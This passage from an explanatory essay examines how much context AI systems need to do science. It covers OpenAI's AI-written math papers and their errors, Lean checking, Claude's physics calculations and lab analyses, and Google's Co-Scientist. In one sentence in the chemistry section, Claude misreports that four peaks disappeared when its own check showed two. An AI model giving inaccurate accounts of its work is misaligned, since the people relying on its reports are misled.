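Mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions. Mathematicians everywhere understand a conjecture in much the same way, and a reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If someone writes the proof in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step. Google DeepMind says leading models now outperform human experts on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. In February 2026, mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, with ten research problems they had kept unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which pairs a proof writer with a checker that looks for flaws, had the best result, solving six in the week allowed.

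OpenAI released far more in October, when it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that most results followed one fixed procedure. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, people usually supplied little more than the problem.

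Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI has released neither the model nor the prompts, and a prompt could contain one sentence or ten pages of hints. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can replicate the results. The source of the ideas behind an earlier result is disputed. In September, OpenAI published the model's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

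The proofs are easier to check than the account of how the model produced them, but much of the checking remains. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error the day after the release and has revised 14 others. These 17 papers are about 2% of the manuscripts, but that counts only the mistakes found so far. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

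Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If the formal version accidentally assumes a number that is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about that number. Somebody who knows the problem still has to read the definitions, though this usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

Even in mathematics, some conventions are less public than they look. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems listed on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. The problems were well stated, but the context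 missing was what it meant for the site to list them as open.

### Hard to calculate, easy to check

Some calculations in physics are nearly as self-contained as a conjecture. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026), a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, describes a public challenge he set for AI companies. He asked them to calculate a nine-loop amplitude in N=4 super-Yang–Mills, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Physicists calculate such quantities as a series of corrections, and each additional loop takes far more work. Claude met the challenge about a month later.

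Von Hippel wanted a problem that was out of reach because it needed too much computation, and he had attempted something similar himself. He did not want one that depended on a new idea, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it. The result is therefore good evidence about Claude's ability to carry out a long calculation. It is much weaker evidence about unstated context, because the theory and methods for such calculations were already in print. Anthropic published his account, so the report of Claude's success comes from the company that makes it.

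*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) explains in more detail how a person can trust a calculation without following it. BootLoops is a toolkit of programs that a language model can run and extend. Its main results so far concern Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Schwartz calls exact formulas for these integrals "hard to produce and easy to check".

A much simpler integral shows why. Suppose a model claims that

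$$\int_0^1 \frac{dx}{1+x^2} = \frac{\pi}{4}$$

A separate program can estimate the left side by adding up thin slices, and anyone can look up $\pi$. Both sides come to 0.785398…, and if they still agree after 30 digits, the claim is almost certainly right, however the model arrived at it. A Feynman integral also depends on quantities such as masses and energies, so Schwartz tests the formula $F$ against an independent numerical value $I$ at several settings $s_k$ that played no part in finding it. He accepts the formula only if

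$$\frac{|F(s_k) - I(s_k)|}{|I(s_k)|} < 10^{-30}$$

at every one of them.

Claude obtained formulas for 30 integrals in this way. Other physicists had already published answers for 15 of them, and Claude's formulas match all 15. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other 15. He set the targets and the standard of proof, while programs computed every number, so that "no result rests on the model's judgment." He acknowledges that agreement to 30 digits isn't a mathematical proof. The test would also miss a mistake in setting up the problem, because $F$ and $I$ could match perfectly for the wrong integral. BootLoops therefore separately checks that each family of integrals matches the physicist's diagram before the main calculation begins.

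### Two sentences or 30,000 tokens

Laboratory data can meet the conditions too. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test on a routine sample from a contract laboratory. Claude Opus 5 received raw files from two instruments. One shows where the hydrogen atoms sit in a molecule, and the other separates a sample into its components and measures each. Given a two-sentence prompt, Claude finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. Its hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's, and it put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

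The prompt was short partly because its author knew enough chemistry to name three processing steps in a specialist's shorthand, which a newcomer could not have done. Claude supplied the rest, including how to measure purity. It used the main component's share of the ultraviolet signal, a measure so common that nobody had to explain it.

Claude also devised checks on its own work. One file was in an undocumented format, so Claude worked out the encoding and confirmed its reading by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. In another step, it reported that four peaks had disappeared, but its own check showed that only two had. The stream lab could also hand over an undocumented file from a data logger, provided the logger records totals to compare with. This check would not reveal whether somebody had knocked gauge 4, because the totals would match either way.

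The test covered one ordinary sample, and Anthropic made the comparison itself. The time saved is also uncertain. Anthropic says this kind of analysis usually takes a chemist 30 to 60 minutes, but the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for each hydrogen spectrum. If the work takes only two minutes, even a short review could take up the time saved.

In Anthropic's other experiment in the same article, two Claude models designed small proteins to attach to particular target proteins. This needed a much longer brief, a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, or perhaps 20,000 words. People then approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific guidance. Two outside companies made and tested the 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) attached to their targets, compared with 10–15% in typical campaigns. The successful designs covered 14 of the 15 targets.

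Nobody supervised the science in this experiment, but the agents had far more written context than most colleagues give each other. Anthropic could spread the effort of writing it over 15 targets. Every run used the long prompt, so the results don't show whether a two-sentence prompt would have worked nearly as well.

### When the system's guess beat the expert's

Context from an expert might even do harm if the expert is wrong. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted cell regeneration.

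Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist is a better judge than Peltz. If two of the five worked and the drugs had been divided at random, both would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The result also comes from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there don't help patients. Still, it was sensible to let the system choose without Peltz's opinion, because the question was clear, much of the relevant knowledge was in print, and a laboratory test could expose a bad pick. If the system had started from his two favourites, it might have concentrated on defending them.

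The better-known case involves José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before publishing the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations and ranked his team's own highest: some of the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

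Critics have since argued that the answer was less secret than it sounds. In 2023, Penadés's group had published a paper reporting that the genetic elements involved take tails from viruses. Co-Scientist still had to infer that tails from different viruses could carry the same element into different species. To test how large a step that was, someone could give the same description and papers to a dozen microbiologists outside the group who don't know the answer, and count how many rank it first.

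Penadés and his team don't seem to have been misled, since they reached the same conclusion as Co-Scientist. They spent much of their decade of work proving the idea, and a good guess in the first week would not have replaced all of those experiments. Co-Scientist lacked the team's unpublished evidence, but it had a description of the puzzle from someone who knew which facts were puzzling.

### Choosing problems to suit the model

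Schwartz's first project with Claude took 110 drafts, and he had to find most of the serious errors himself. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he later stopped giving Claude the kind of problem he would give a student and looked for problems that suited it. Claude knows something about almost every field, writes code well and reads quickly. BootLoops grew out of this approach. Its premise is that a method one field uses every day may answer a question in another, and that few people know both fields well enough to notice.

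One example is a quantity that statisticians call the evidence, the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over whatever the hypothesis leaves unknown. Schwartz illustrates it with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten. If the coin is fair, the probability of that particular sequence is $1/2^{10} = 1/1024$. If the coin has some unknown bias $x$, and every bias is equally likely beforehand, it is

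$$\int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{495}$$

so the data favour a biased coin by about 2.1 to 1. Biologists face a far larger version of this integral when they compare possible family trees for several species, and they usually estimate it by random sampling. The integral has the same form as a Feynman integral, so the physicists' tools can sometimes calculate it exactly.

An exact answer still depends on the assumption that every bias was equally likely. Someone who knows that the coin came straight from a mint would assume that $x$ is close to one half, and the ratio would fall towards 1. Claude could compute the ratio to 30 digits under either assumption, but couldn't tell from the digits which assumption fits the coin.

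BootLoops makes some of these hidden choices visible when it checks published numbers. It sorts the numbers into those that anyone can reproduce from the published inputs, those that follow only under conventions nobody stated, those that the publication leaves undetermined, and those that nobody can examine. A convention can decide whether a site meets the American limit for ozone. Officials must drop the last digits of a three-year figure instead of rounding it, so a site with a figure of 70.9 parts per billion counts as 70 and meets the limit, while rounding would give 71 and put it over. An agent can look up this rule because it is public, but the stream lab's rule for duplicate readings is unstated, so the lab's numbers would fall in the second group.

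The new method produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields over three months, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. They include an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages. But many of the connections Claude found were at first "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable", and Schwartz needed specialists to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model. The BootLoops paper thanks 23 people for advice and collaboration. Anthropic funded the project but does not endorse the results.

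Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends to just agree with it in fields he doesn't know. He can use his acceptance test to catch wrong integrals in any field, but not to notice that a correct answer addresses a question ecologists stopped asking years ago.

### Has the need for context gone, or moved?

In most of these cases, people contributed before the agent started and after it finished, and left the work in between to the agent.

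| Work | What people supplied beforehand | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics | Problems and prompts | Chose what to publish; found errors |
| Chemical analysis | Raw files and a two-sentence prompt | Compared it with the laboratory's results |
| Protein design | A prompt of about 30,000 tokens | Made and tested 1,320 designs |
| Liver drugs | The question | Tested the drugs on cells |
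| BootLoops | Targets and standards of proof | Said which results mattered |

This can save the expert real effort. The ecologist could say in a sentence that nobody would care about a finding, without first explaining ecology. Her judgement was as tacit as any in the earlier cases, but she could apply it to a concrete result.

The saving shrinks as the number of drafts grows. If each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts took a mathematician ten hours to read, reading them all would take 7,220 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work. A Lean version removes much of the work of checking a proof, but readers still have to work out whether the theorem is worth knowing and how the proof works. Infobae reports that one mathematician's colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

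Models may also be starting to generate the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of OpenAI's problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspect the model generated them rather than anyone at the company. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, people supplied even less beforehand than the table suggests, though people would still have had to pick 372 groups of results from the output on about 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help show which well-stated problems the model still can't solve, and so whether a complete statement of a problem is enough for the model to solve it.

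The chemists' sample needed very little context at any stage, because both the purpose and the method of the analysis were standard. In Schwartz's projects outside physics, he could supply less context during the work, but much of what he left out had to come later from a specialist's opinion of the result. It is hard to tell from these cases how much of science is like the chemists' sample, because people chose most of them expecting a model to do well or wanting to see whether it could. Schwartz thinks most science is unlike mathematics, where someone can state a problem fully and check the answer with certainty. He could also drop a problem that suited Claude badly and pick another, which a hydrologist can't do when a town wants to know whether its river will flood.

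### What the laboratories' own measures leave out

AI companies also measure how much research their models can do alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a system tries to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks at least 16 hours long, which is near the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

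These are large gains, but somebody had to write down each task and decide how to score it before the models could be tested. The agent on CORE-Bench also receives the original code, which settles many of the choices that made Cui and Alexander's repeated analyses disagree. High scores therefore show that models do well once a task meets the conditions, but they don't measure how many of a scientist's tasks meet them or how long she would need to get a task into that form.

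In data on sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic found that success depended on how well people understood the problem they were trying to solve, not on whether they had trained in coding. It concludes that coding agents are "not substituting for domain expertise". The pattern doesn't prove that expertise caused the success, because people who understand a problem may also delegate easier parts of it. But knowing which parts to delegate is itself part of expertise, and it need not appear in the prompt.
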